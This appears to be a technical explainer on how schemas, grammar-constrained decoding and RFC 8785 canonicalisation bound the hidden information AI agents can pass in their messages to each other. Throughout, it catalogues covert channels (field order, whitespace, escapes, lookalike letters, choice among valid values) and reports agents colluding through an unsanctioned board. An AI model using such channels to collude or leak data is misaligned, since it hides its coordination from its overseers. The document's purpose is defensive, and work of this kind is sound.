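# Schemas and grammar-constrained decoding as limits on what AI agents can hide in their messages

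## What is spare entropy in a message between AI agents?

AI agents can word most of the messages they send each other in more than one way. An agent reporting a finished task, for example, may write "done", "finished" or "all complete". A second agent that knows what to look for can get hidden information from the choice, while a person who checks the message for its meaning finds nothing wrong. Spare entropy, a measure from information theory, is the uncertainty in bits that remains about a message for someone who already knows everything its sender is allowed to convey. Engineers can reduce spare entropy with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a message must have and the values each may take, and with constrained decoding, which generates text while blocking every continuation that would break the schema.

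### Agents, tokens and JSON

The agents discussed here run on large language models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, define such an agent by its loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and the outcomes back into text. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when each can affect what the others do or know, whether through a structured call, a message in plain English or a shared file. Reid and colleagues found that organisations still rarely connect agents by design. Coding tools already do, by having one agent hand sub-tasks to parallel workers, and some customer-service systems have a router agent that passes each query to a specialist.

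A language model writes a message one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software samples one of them, so the same model with the same instructions may word the same report differently on two runs. The receiver gets only the tokens, so the number of possible token sequences limits how much information the message can carry. *StateBridge* (2026), a study of agents that exchange their internal numerical states instead of text, gives this limit as K log2 V bits for K tokens from a vocabulary of V, or roughly 1,101 bits for 64 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000. The limit is very loose, because most of those sequences are gibberish that any overseer would reject. A format lowers it by ruling sequences out. Internal states have no such limit from counting alone; what they can carry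 depends on numerical precision and on how well the receiver can interpret them.

JSON is the usual notation for messages with a fixed format. A JSON object is a list of named fields and their values inside curly brackets. Programs can parse it unambiguously, and a schema can specify which fields must appear and what each may contain.

### Why an overseer wants only the visible content

People and programs supervise agents largely by reading what the agents write to each other, which works only if the text means what it appears to mean. Reid and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. Agents may coordinate by steganography, hiding one message inside another that looks harmless, or their communication may drift until people can no longer follow it. Reid and colleagues also describe a simpler leak, in which confidential data slips into a free-form handoff and the next agent cannot tell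 what should have been removed. They think that having a program check the payload against a schema constrains this leak but does not eliminate it.

None of this requires an agent that wants to deceive. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) explains the incentive. If two agents reach their main goal more easily by colluding, and lose reward only when an overseer catches them, then hidden collusion scores higher than honest work or open collusion, and training that rewards the score can push agents towards it. Agents have already coordinated without authorisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. That board was a separate channel,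 whereas a hidden channel in the sense used here sits inside messages that the overseer permits, in a feature that was not meant to carry information.

### The confinement problem

The problem is older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be certain that it passes none of the data to the program's owner. The owner must at least receive a bill, and the program can encode the data in the bill. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the bill's format would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take "more far-reaching measures".

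Lampson's far-reaching measure was to let the customer determine the bill from published prices, so that the program cannot influence it. For leaks through side effects such as the load on the machine, where full enforcement may cost too much, he suggested that a customer who accepts some leakage could settle for a limit on the leak's capacity. A JSON message between two agents is much like Lampson's bill. It has to go through, someone other than the sender can restrict its form, and the sender usually keeps some freedom within those restrictions.

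Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, extends the problem to agents that learn their behaviour instead of following a written specification. He considers a customer who cannot compute the bill and can check only that it looks plausible. She is still guaranteed that the total leak is at most the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages. At 3 bits a message, a thousand messages can leak at most 3,000 bits. He warns that even a leak of a few bits can do great harm, because a sender that can reason about its data may use a single bit to reveal the most damaging fact in the record, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis.

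### Entropy, with a coin

The entropy of an uncertain outcome X is its average surprise:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x and the sum runs over all outcomes. One bit, in TU Berlin's *Entropy and Its Operational Meaning*, is the entropy of a fair coin flip. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to predict, and its entropy is about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has none.

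Suppose one agent tells another whether a task succeeded, and success and failure are equally likely. Let A be the information the sender is allowed to convey, here success or failure, and let M be the message. The format accepts "done" and "finished" for success and "failed" and "unsuccessful" for failure, and the agent picks between the two wordings at random. The four possible messages are equally likely, so H(M) is 2 bits. Someone who already knows A still cannot tell which of the two wordings the agent will send. This remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(M | A), here 1 bit, and it is the spare entropy of the message.

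Suppose further that the sender has privately flipped a fair coin, whose result is the hidden value S. If the sender writes "done" or "failed" for heads and "finished" or "unsuccessful" for tails, the receiver learns S exactly. The mutual information I(S; M | A) is how much learning M reduces uncertainty about S when A is already known, which here is 1 bit. If the sender picked its wording without regard to the coin, the spare entropy would still be 1 bit, but the mutual information would be zero. If the sender follows the coin but picks the wrong wording one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of the spare entropy are noise and about 0.53 bits carry information about S. Spare entropy therefore measures how much hidden information the wording could carry, whether or not the sender uses it.

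### The bound

The letters S and A follow Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, who measures the leak between colluding agents as the mutual information between their hidden state and the transcript, given the allowed task information. For one message, the definition of mutual information gives

I(S; M | A) = H(M | A) − H(M | A, S)

The last term is the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who knows both the permitted information and the hidden value. In the coin example it was the sender's slips. It cannot be negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger:

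I(S; M | A) ≤ H(M | A)

For the second step, fix the permitted information and count the messages that are still possible. The entropy of N possible outcomes is at most log2 N, and it reaches that value only when all N are equally likely. Therefore

I(S; M | A) ≤ H(M | A) ≤ log2 N

where N is the number of messages still possible given A. If some tasks leave more choice than others, taking N from the task with the most choice keeps the bound safe. The receiver may not know A, but that does not help the pair: as long as S has nothing to do with A, a receiver without A learns at most as much about S as a receiver with it.

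The bound covers only the features included in M. If the receiver can also see when a message arrived or which tool the sender called alongside it, those features must be included in M or counted separately. For this reason, Tailor treats text, metadata, tool calls, timing and actions on the environment as parts of one envelope.

The most a sender can pass per message, over every way it might use the channel, is the channel's capacity. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, gives the case that matters most here: when nothing garbles the message on its way, the capacity is log2 of the number of distinguishable outputs, and one can find it by listing them, without any study of probabilities. He applies this to a gate that lets an agent's request through only if it asks for one of D declared capabilities, and puts the capacity at log2(D + 1). The extra one is the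 refusal, because a blocked request is also something a receiver may notice. (The count covers only which capability the agent asked for. Arguments that travel with the request would add to it.)

Real agents may fall short of the ceiling. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes language-model agents that had to develop a code for eight objects. Telling eight objects apart takes log2 8 = 3 bits, but most senders used six or fewer distinct messages for them, which can carry at most about 2.6 bits. A defender should probably not count on this shortfall, because those agents had to negotiate their code through interaction. Schroeder de Witt argues that shared background knowledge can give agents part of a code before they exchange any messages.

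### Permitted messages and normal messages

The two halves of the bound protect against different senders. Suppose a format permits four wordings for the same content, and honest agents use the first 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. An auditor who measures entropy on their logs gets about 0.24 bits per message. A sender trying to pass hidden values can ignore those frequencies, use all four wordings equally often, and pass 2 bits, more than eight times the measured figure. Its H(M | A) depends on its own habits, which the auditor never measured. Even if honest agents had used one wording every time, for a measured entropy of zero, the format would still leave room for 2 bits. A deliberate sender is limited only by the number of messages that the format and its checks permit.

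The measured figure is useful when someone monitors how often each wording appears. In twenty messages, honest agents would produce a rare wording perhaps once, while the deliberate sender would produce about fifteen. Motwani and colleagues explain that a sender trying to avoid detection must follow the distribution of innocuous messages, since an observer who knows that distribution can pick out messages that hardly ever occur in it. If the sender matches the honest frequencies exactly for each task, its entropy H(M | A) equals that of honest agents, and 0.24 bits is a true upper limit.

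Auditors need to compare messages with honest output task by task. Suppose honest agents write "done" for short tasks and "finished" for long ones, so the task determines the word. An auditor who checks only that both words appear about equally often would miss a sender that ignores the task's length and chooses the word by its coin flip. A guarantee against a deliberate sender must therefore be based on the number of permitted messages. The entropy of honest output supports a weaker claim, which depends on monitoring that compares messages from similar tasks.

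### A task report, in prose and in JSON

The counting in later sections uses a small example in which an agent finishes a piece of work and sends another agent a report containing six items of information.

| Field | Content | Accepted values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| status | state of the task | done, partial, blocked, failed |
| priority | urgency of the next step | low, medium, high |
| confidence | how sure the agent is of the status | a number from 0 to 1 |
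| assignee | agent that should take the next step | agent_1 to agent_8 |
| evidence_id | stored record that supports the report | E01 to E16 |
| note | anything else worth knowing | text of at most 40 characters |

Status, priority, assignee and evidence_id are enumerated fields, meaning that their values come from a fixed, finite list. The note is a free-text field. In loose prose, the report might read:

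> Good news, the login page works, apart from one image that loads slowly. I'm about 85% sure of that. Nothing urgent, so agent 3 could pick it up next. Record 11 has the proof.

The same report in JSON:

```json
{
  "status": "done",
  "priority": "low",
  "confidence": 0.85,
  "assignee": "agent_3",
  "evidence_id": "E11",
  "note": "one image loads slowly"
}
```

In the prose version, the agent could have left out the greeting, reordered the sentences, or written "fairly confident" instead of "about 85% sure". The JSON version removes most of this freedom, but even with the content fixed, the agent could still reorder the fields, remove the line breaks, or write 0.85 as 0.850.

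### Same content, fewer forms

A designer can cut the number of possible messages by standardising how content is written or by restricting what content can be sent. Standardising, or canonicalisation, maps all ways of writing the same content to one agreed form. A trusted checker, a program between the agents that neither of them controls, can sort the fields, strip the spaces and rewrite 0.850 as 0.85 without removing anything the receiver needs. Restricting content, for example by deleting the note field or accepting only "low" and "high" as a priority, prevents the sender from reporting some things that may matter for the task.

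The difference shows in the arithmetic. The entropy of a message splits into two parts:

H(M) = I(M; A) + H(M | A)

The first part is the permitted information that the message conveys, and the second is spare entropy. Canonicalisation reduces the spare entropy without changing the permitted information, while cutting content can reduce both. A checker that rewrites the message cannot increase the information hidden in it, because processing a message without any further input cannot increase the information it carries about anything. This result is called the data-processing inequality, and Metere uses it for his gate.

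Some spare entropy remains however strictly a message is formatted. If agent_3 and agent_5 are equally free and equally able, the sender can name either, and both reports are true, useful and correctly formatted. Motwani and colleagues make a similar point about paraphrasing, where a program rewords each message to destroy hidden patterns in the wording. Paraphrasing leaves the entropy in the meaning, and it often makes the agents worse at their task. Tailor divides the spare entropy in a loosely formatted message into three sources: interchangeable tool names, the order of the metadata and the choice between acceptable plans. Canonicalisation, together with a list of allowed names, largely removes the first two but leaves the choice of plan.

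The text of a message doesn't always show whether a difference in wording is also a difference in content. In Tailor's illustration, a planning assistant sends a tool, a priority and a decision, and a lax checker accepts both "report" and "notify" as the tool. Merging the two loses nothing if they are names for the same tool. But if "report" files a record and "notify" wakes up an engineer, merging them removes a distinction the agent needed to make. Whoever writes the schema has to know whether the two words mean the same thing.

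## How does constrained decoding force a message into a schema?

A schema on its own is only a description, and a language model can ignore it. Constrained decoding enforces it. Before each token is chosen, software running beside the model works out which tokens could still lead to a message that fits the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, without changing the model itself.

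In JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON messages, part of the schema for the task report looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": { "enum": ["done", "partial", "blocked", "failed"] },
    "confidence": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1 },
    "note": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 40 }
  },
  "required": ["status", "confidence", "note"],
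  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Keywords such as `enum` and `maxLength` each restrict what a message can contain. The last line matters because JSON Schema by default allows an object to contain fields that the schema doesn't define.

### From schema to token mask

The software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text out of smaller parts. The rule for the status field, with a vertical bar for "or", is:

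```
status → "done" | "partial" | "blocked" | "failed"
```

It then builds a parser, which reads the message from left to right and tracks its position in the grammar. A flat report needs only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. One state might be "inside the status value, after the letters d and o". Objects nested to any depth need a parser with a stack, a list of the open brackets that determines which one must close next.

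The parser's state determines which tokens may follow. Let x be the text so far, V the model's vocabulary and L the set of all messages that fit the schema. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the valid tokens as

c(x) = { v ∈ V : xvy ∈ L for some string y }

A token is valid, in other words, if at least one way of finishing the message after it would satisfy the schema. This list is the token mask. The software then divides the probabilities of the remaining tokens by their sum, so that they add up to one again:

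q(v | x) = p(v | x) / Σ p(t | x), with the sum over all t in c(x)

Here p is the model's own probability for a token, and q is the probability after masking, which is zero for any token the mask excludes. The sampler draws a token from q, the parser moves forward, and the loop repeats until the sampler draws the end-of-text token, which the mask allows only once the object is complete.

Suppose the model has just written the opening quotation mark of the status value, and that every candidate word is a single token. With invented probabilities, the step looks like this:

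| Next token | Model's probability | In the mask? | Probability after masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| finished | 0.40 | no | 0 |
| done | 0.30 | yes | 0.625 |
| complete | 0.12 | no | 0 |
| partial | 0.10 | yes | 0.208 |
| failed | 0.06 | yes | 0.125 |
| blocked | 0.02 | yes | 0.042 |

The four valid tokens had a total probability of 0.48, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.48. Before masking, the sender could report success in three ways, and its choice among them could carry up to log2 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of hidden information. Masking leaves only one way, so the sender can no longer hide information in how it reports success.

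Masking also lowers the probability that the model reports success. The model put 82% of its probability on words for success, but "done" gets only 62.5% after masking, while "failed" rises from 6% to 12.5%. The software doesn't account for synonyms, so renormalisation spreads the probability of "finished" and "complete" across all the valid words instead of adding it all to "done". Listing the valid words in the model's instructions should reduce this problem, since the model can then put that probability on "done" itself.

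### Keeping the mask cheap

Computing c(x) can take a lot of computation. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 about 262,000, and a naive program would run the parser on every token at every step. Token boundaries also don't always match the boundaries of the grammar's symbols. The word "blocked" may be split into the tokens "block" and "ed", and one token may contain both the closing quotation mark of a value and the comma after it. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engines deal with this. A lexer reads the text character by character and keeps a list of the symbols that the characters so far could still become, while the parser advances only when a symbol is complete.

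Because of this mismatch, several token sequences can spell the same text. For example, "done" can be one token or "d" followed by "one". The sender's choice between them can't pass hidden information when the agents exchange text, because the receiver sees the same four letters either way, but it could if they exchanged token IDs.

Current engines save time by doing much of the work in advance:

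- Outlines turns the schema into a regular expression, a pattern that a finite automaton can check, and prepares its masks before generation starts. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, measured median preparation times of roughly 3.5 to 8 seconds per schema on most of their collections.
- XGrammar sorts the vocabulary for each parser state into tokens that are always acceptable, tokens that never are, and tokens whose validity depends on the context. Only the last group needs the parser during generation.
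- llguidance arranges the vocabulary as a tree of shared beginnings. If no valid message can continue with "bl", it skips every token that starts with those letters.
- Parser stack classification (PSC) works out in advance exactly which stacks permit each token, and merges these conditions into one automaton. During generation it reads the stack once and looks up a finished mask.

Published speed rankings conflict. On JSON schemas with Llama 3's vocabulary, the PSC team measured 2.3 microseconds per mask for its own method, 73 for llguidance and about 26,000 for XGrammar. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on tool-calling formats in which XGrammar was fast and llguidance was slow, at about 250 to more than 1,000 microseconds per token. The two teams used different grammars, and each was comparing its own engine with rivals, so a designer would have to time the engines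 on the schema in question. PSC also takes about half a minute to a minute to prepare a typical JSON schema, but this hardly matters for a message format that rarely changes, because the preparation is done once per schema.

Some shortcuts that speed up constrained decoding also loosen the mask, which matters more to a defender than the time saved. According to the PSC paper, Syncode, another engine, saves time by examining only the first two grammar symbols in each token, so it lets certain invalid tokens through. Length limits can also tempt developers to take shortcuts because they add work. To enforce a 40-character limit on the note, the parser has to count characters, and a naive engine prepares a separate mask for every value of the count. XGrammar-2 still enforces the limit but compresses these nearly identical states, which cut its average preparation time in one test from 535 to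 5 milliseconds.

### Masking distorts the model's probabilities

The mask allows a token if a valid ending can follow it, however unlikely the model is to write that ending. Suppose that after the opening quotation mark the model gives "done" and "block" a probability of 0.3 each, with the rest on words that the schema forbids. After "block", it gives "ing" a probability of 0.9 and "ed" 0.1. Without the mask, the model would produce "done" with probability 0.30 and "blocked" with probability 0.03, so 91% of its valid outputs would be "done" and 9% would be "blocked".

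With masking, "done" and "block" are both valid and equally likely at the first step, so each gets 50%. After "block", only "ed" is valid, so the sampler must take it. "Blocked" therefore appears half the time, more than five times as often as it should.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let h(x) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from x, would end with a valid message. The model's true probability for the next token, given that the whole message will be valid, is

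p(v | x, valid) = p(v | x) · h(xv) / h(x)

In the example, h is 1 after "done", 0.1 after "block" and 0.33 before either, so the probability of "done" is 0.3 × 1 / 0.33 ≈ 0.91. Masking treats h(xv) as 1 wherever it is above zero. Computing its actual value requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is generally infeasible.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed the effect on Mixtral, an open language model. They asked it for a binary string ending in 1, which it produces about 90% of the time when unconstrained. Their grammar accepted only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because any output that started with 0 had to be 00000.

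Grammar-aligned decoding is the task of sampling valid outputs with the same relative probabilities the model gives them. Drawing complete messages and discarding the invalid ones does this exactly, but takes far too long when valid messages are rare. ASAp instead starts as ordinary masking, records how much probability each sample lost to invalid continuations, and uses that record to correct later samples. It approaches the right distribution over many samples, though *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that it becomes slow when there are many different errors to discover. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small correction for each grammar on 1,000 unconstrained outputs. On average, their method came four to five times closer to the target distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking,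 whereas ASAp ran up to 20 times slower than masking.

The distortion changes how often each valid message occurs but not how many valid messages there are, so the log2 N limit on a hidden channel stays the same. However, it changes what an auditor sees as normal traffic. In the example, the status field has the same two possible messages either way, but its entropy is about 0.44 bits under the model's true distribution and 1 bit under masking. Anyone who monitors how often agents use each value should therefore collect the honest baseline with the same engine and schema, and collect it again after upgrading either.

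### Valid form, wrong value

If the engine implements the whole schema and the model finishes its message, the message has the right form. Nothing in this guarantees that the values are right. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, had models write calls to web services and used masks built from each service's official description. Illegal addresses, methods and arguments fell to zero. The share of correct calls more than doubled on their synthetic tasks, but a call can be entirely legal and still ask for the wrong thing. The PSC experiments include a similar case with JSON. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, produced exactly the expected object on its first attempt in 55.6% of tasks without constraints and in 68.7% with the schema enforced, so about three objects in ten were still wrong. (Whether strict formats help or harm a model's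 reasoning is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

Masking can leave more than one valid value for a field. If two assignees are equally suitable, the mask allows both names, so a model could signal through its choice between them without any token being blocked.

The mask also does not ensure that the message ends. If the schema sets no limit on the number of digits in a number, the mask always permits another digit, and generation may reach the token limit before the object is closed. The output is then only the beginning of a valid message, which the receiving program has to recognise and discard.

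### Keywords that engines ignore

The guarantee also assumes that the engine enforces every keyword in the schema, and many engines don't. Geng and colleagues tested six systems on about 10,000 real schemas, counting how many each system accepted without an error and how many its output then satisfied. Of the hard schemas from the code-sharing site GitHub, XGrammar accepted 69% but produced valid output for only 28%. Guidance, a framework built on llguidance, accepted 60% and produced valid output for 41%. OpenAI's service accepted only 9%, but all its outputs for those were valid. It is inconvenient when a provider refuses a schema it cannot enforce, but the designer at least knows that the schema isn't being enforced.

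Geng and colleagues also ran the four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks messages that the schema allows, and under-constrained if it lets through messages that the schema forbids. The table gives the number of categories in which each kind of failure occurred at least once:

| Failure | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
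| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schema does not compile | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Over-constrained | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Under-constrained | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

The last row matters by far the most for limiting a hidden channel. An engine that ignores `maxLength` allows a note of any length where the schema sets a limit of 40 characters, and one that ignores `maximum` allows a confidence of 85,302,117 instead of 0.85. Ordinary use will not reveal the gap, because the schema still looks strict and honest agents may keep to it anyway.

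These figures date from early 2025, and the engines have changed since. In the PSC team's 2026 test, XGrammar handled all of the JSON examples correctly and llguidance 99.9% of them. But the team used only schemas from the MaskBench benchmark that MaskBench's conversion script had translated correctly, which probably excluded many of the difficult ones. *DConstrain* (2026), an engine for diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right, failed to compile 18.6% of its schemas. The largest group of failures came from unsupported keywords or combinations of them. Others came from `oneOf`, which requires that exactly one of several alternatives fits, and `allOf`, which requires that all of them do.

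No engine will enforce a limit that appears only in the schema's human-readable description, such as when the note is described as "at most 40 characters" but has no `maxLength`. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of web services that agents use as tools, looks for fields whose permitted values appear only in such descriptions. A defender can catch both problems as the official test suite does, by giving the engine messages that break each rule in turn and confirming that it blocks every one.

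### Where to enforce the schema

A mask works inside the sampler, so it protects only those who trust the sampler's operator. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that masking requires access to the model's probabilities at every step, which an outside party usually lacks. Some model providers now apply masks on their own servers, using a schema the customer supplies. A designer can also enforce the schema after the message is written, with a validator that accepts or rejects the message without changing it, or with a trusted checker that extracts the values and writes a new message from them.

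| Enforcement | If only the model is untrusted | If the sender also runs the sampler | Freedom left to the sender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask in the sampler | holds | fails | any text the grammar allows |
| Validator that rejects | holds | holds | any valid spelling of any valid value |
| Checker that rewrites | holds | holds | any valid value |

If an overseer controls the computer a model runs on, the model can only hide information by shifting probability among the tokens the mask allows. If another company operates the sending agent, that company can switch the mask off or edit the message afterward, and the receiver would not know. A validator works regardless of how the sender produced the text, provided that every message has to pass through it.

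A validator can also accept values that the specification forbids. *MCPGuard* (2026) compares the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, with the libraries that implement it. In one example, the specification limits a field called `costPriority` to values from 0 to 1, but the matching field in the library has no such limit. A validator that relied on the library's version would accept a value of 7.

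Even a validator that checks every rule in the schema forwards the message exactly as the sender wrote it. The receiver can therefore see whether the sender wrote 0.85 or 0.850, unless a checker rewrites the number. Neither the validator nor the checker removes the sender's choice between 0.85 and 0.84.

A sender can also signal through rejections if the receiver can tell that the validator or checker has blocked a message. A rejection is then one more outcome to count, like the refusal in Metere's gate, and a sender with unlimited retries can trigger as many as it likes. A mask therefore helps even where a checker provides the guarantee. Without a mask, the small Llama model that Geng and colleagues used met the schema for 90% of simple function calls but only 13% of the hard GitHub schemas, and deliberate failures would be hard to tell apart from so many accidental ones. With a mask, honest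 agents rarely fail, so the checker can be set to allow very few retries, and repeated rejections can be treated as a reason to investigate.

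## Which choices do fixed field order and canonical serialisation remove?

A sender can still write a message that satisfies its schema in many ways. The six fields of the task report can appear in any order, and a program that looks up fields by name gets the same report from all of them. The sender has six fields to choose from at the start of the object, then five, and so on down to one, which makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. For n fields there are n! orders, so the choice can carry up to

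log2(n!) bits

A sender who can choose the order of fields can hide log2 720 ≈ 9.49 bits in a message with six fields, and about 21.8 bits in one with ten. The sender could pass a 128-bit encryption key in 14 six-field task reports without changing any values.

### What JSON leaves open

JSON leaves several choices to the writer, including field order. The table shows which of three tools removes each choice: a validator that applies the schema to the finished message, a token mask, or re-serialisation, in which a trusted checker parses the message and writes it out again.

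| Choice | Example | Schema validator | Token mask | Re-serialisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field order | `status` first or `note` first | no | if the engine fixes one order | yes |
| Whitespace between symbols | one line or indented | no | if the engine fixes one layout | yes |
| String escapes | `done` or `\u0064one` | no | if the grammar bars needless escapes | yes |
| Duplicate fields | `status` appears twice | not reliably | if the grammar allows each field once | yes |
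| Missing values | note absent, `null` or empty | if the schema allows only one of these | if the schema allows only one of these | with an added rule |
| Aliases | `report` or `notify` | if the schema lists one name | if the schema lists one name | with a list of aliases |
| Unicode forms | é as one character or two | with a restricted alphabet | with a restricted alphabet | with added normalisation |
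| Lookalike letters | Latin o or Cyrillic o | with a restricted alphabet | with a restricted alphabet | with a list of lookalikes |
| Invisible characters | a zero-width space or none | with a restricted alphabet | with a restricted alphabet | with an added filter |

Some of these choices can hide more data than field order can. JSON allows spaces, tabs and line breaks between any two symbols (brackets, colons, commas, field names and values). The task report has 25 symbols and therefore 24 gaps. Choosing between one space and none in each gap can hide 24 bits, and longer runs of spaces can hide more.

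Escapes replace a character in a string with its code number, so `\u0064` stands for the letter d. Some code numbers contain letters, which can be upper or lower case. A sender can therefore write "done" in 36 ways, and the choice among them can carry about 5.2 bits, but a JSON parser turns them all into the same four letters.

Missing values can hide less information. A sender with nothing to add can leave the note out, set it to `null` or send an empty string, and this choice can carry log2 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A schema removes the choice by making the note a required string, which leaves only the empty string. An optional field with a default value has the same problem, because the sender can omit it or write out the default.

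The last three rows of the table matter mainly for the note. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, can encode é as a single character or as an e followed by a separate accent. It also has Cyrillic letters that look just like the Latin a, e, o and y. The note "one image loads slowly" contains eight such letters, so the choice of which to swap could carry 8 bits that a human reader would not see. The note is 22 characters long, so 18 invisible characters would also fit under the 40-character limit. A schema can remove all these choices with a `pattern` that accepts only unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation, but agents can then no longer write notes in Russian or spell many people's names correctly.

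### Why a schema leaves order and whitespace open

JSON Schema describes data, and field order and whitespace are not part of that data. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines an object as an unordered set of properties, as does an earlier published version, JSON Schema (2019). The 2026 draft also places whitespace and formatting outside the scope of the language, and requires that two equal inputs always get the same validation result. A validator that rejected a report because `note` came before `status` would therefore violate the draft.

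Under the draft, two strings are equal only if they match character for character after parsing. A validator must therefore accept "done" however the sender escaped it, but it treats the two forms of é as different strings. A free-text field accepts both forms, but an enumerated field that lists only one rejects the other.

Dusseault and colleagues leave the behaviour for duplicate fields undefined, since an object in their data model cannot have two properties with the same name. If a report contains both `"status": "done"` and `"status": "failed"`, the validator may keep one value and the receiver's parser the other. The checker should reject such a message, or at least never forward the original text.

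### What current services and engines do

A grammar describes text, so an engine that turns a schema into a grammar has to decide details the schema leaves open, such as field order. If the engine allows any order, the mask after the opening bracket permits all six field names. Fixing the order leaves only one permitted name and removes the 9.49 bits that the order could carry.

The large providers now fix the order of fields. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, promises fields in the order the schema lists them. OpenAI also makes every field required and bars extra ones, though a developer can imitate an optional field by allowing `null`. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced the same ordering for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google's older documentation, as a developer quotes it in *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve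 Key Ordering?*, gave alphabetical order as the default. Schema order and alphabetical order both remove the hidden channel, because the sender does not choose the order.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a slightly different rule, in which required fields come first and optional ones follow, each group in schema order. The sender can still choose which optional fields to include, but that choice fixes the order. A request may have up to 24 optional fields, so if each had a default that the sender could either write out or omit, they could carry 24 bits. To keep the grammar small, Anthropic advises developers to make such fields required and have the model write the default, which also closes this channel.

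Anthropic's service also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enumerated values. If a schema lists "Conversation topic 3", the output may contain "Conversation Topic 3" without an error, so a defender can't assume that a list of four values allows only four strings. According to the guide, this typically affects the first letter of a word after a space, so single words such as "done" are probably safer. A checker can remove the variation by ignoring case when it matches values and then writing the schema's spelling, provided that no two values differ only in capitalisation.

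Whitespace gets less attention than field order. Anthropic's guide specifies the order of fields but not the spacing between them. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, lets the model put whitespace between fields by default. Its *structured outputs* settings include an option for compact output, but only with the XGrammar and guidance engines. The Guidance framework does not allow flexible whitespace unless the developer turns it on. Two teams that use the same schema may therefore leave their agents very different amounts of freedom.

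Field order can vary between engines as well. A forum reply in *Does LMFE_STRICT_JSON_FIELD_ORDER not work?* mentions reports that LM Format Enforcer, another engine, sometimes ignores its setting for fixed order, and that Outlines has similar trouble. This is weak evidence, but a defender can easily test an engine by requesting an object with its fields in the wrong order.

### Rewriting the message under RFC 8785

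A checker that rewrites every message doesn't depend on the sender's engine. It needs a rule that allows only one way to write each JSON object. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines such a rule for use with digital signatures, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). A signature covers exact bytes, so adding one space to a signed message invalidates the signature even though the data hasn't changed.

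JCS accepts only objects without duplicate field names, and strings that are valid Unicode. It then applies these rules:

- Whitespace between symbols disappears.
- The words `true`, `false` and `null` stay as they are.
- In strings, a quotation mark or backslash gets a backslash in front of it. Five control characters, including the tab and the line break, have fixed short escapes such as `\t` and `\n`. The other control characters in the traditional range use their code number in lowercase. Every other character appears as itself.
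- Numbers have one fixed spelling each, which the next section covers.
- Fields appear in ascending order of their names. The program compares names by the numeric codes of their characters, so a computer's language settings make no difference. It sorts nested objects in the same way, including objects inside lists.
- The program encodes the result in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes.

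The task report then has a single form:

```json
{"assignee":"agent_3","confidence":0.85,"evidence_id":"E11","note":"one image loads slowly","priority":"low","status":"done"}
```

All 720 field orders, every layout and every escaped spelling produce this same line. The model can still write the fields in any order, because the checker sorts them afterwards. People may find the sorted result harder to read. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of a postal address whose fields end up in the order address, city, name, state, zip.

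A checker that uses JCS as a defence has to forward the canonical text and discard the original. Most users of JCS don't do this. In a typical signature scheme, the two parties compute the canonical form only to check the signature, and they send the message in its original form. This would leave the hidden channel open, because the receiver would still see the sender's field order and spacing.

### Differences that JCS keeps

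JCS preserves anything that could be a difference in the data, including the order of lists, because some lists are rankings or sequences of steps. If the report cited four evidence records instead of one, the sender could list them in 4! = 24 different orders, enough to encode about 4.6 bits. If the order means nothing, the schema's author can have the checker sort the list too.

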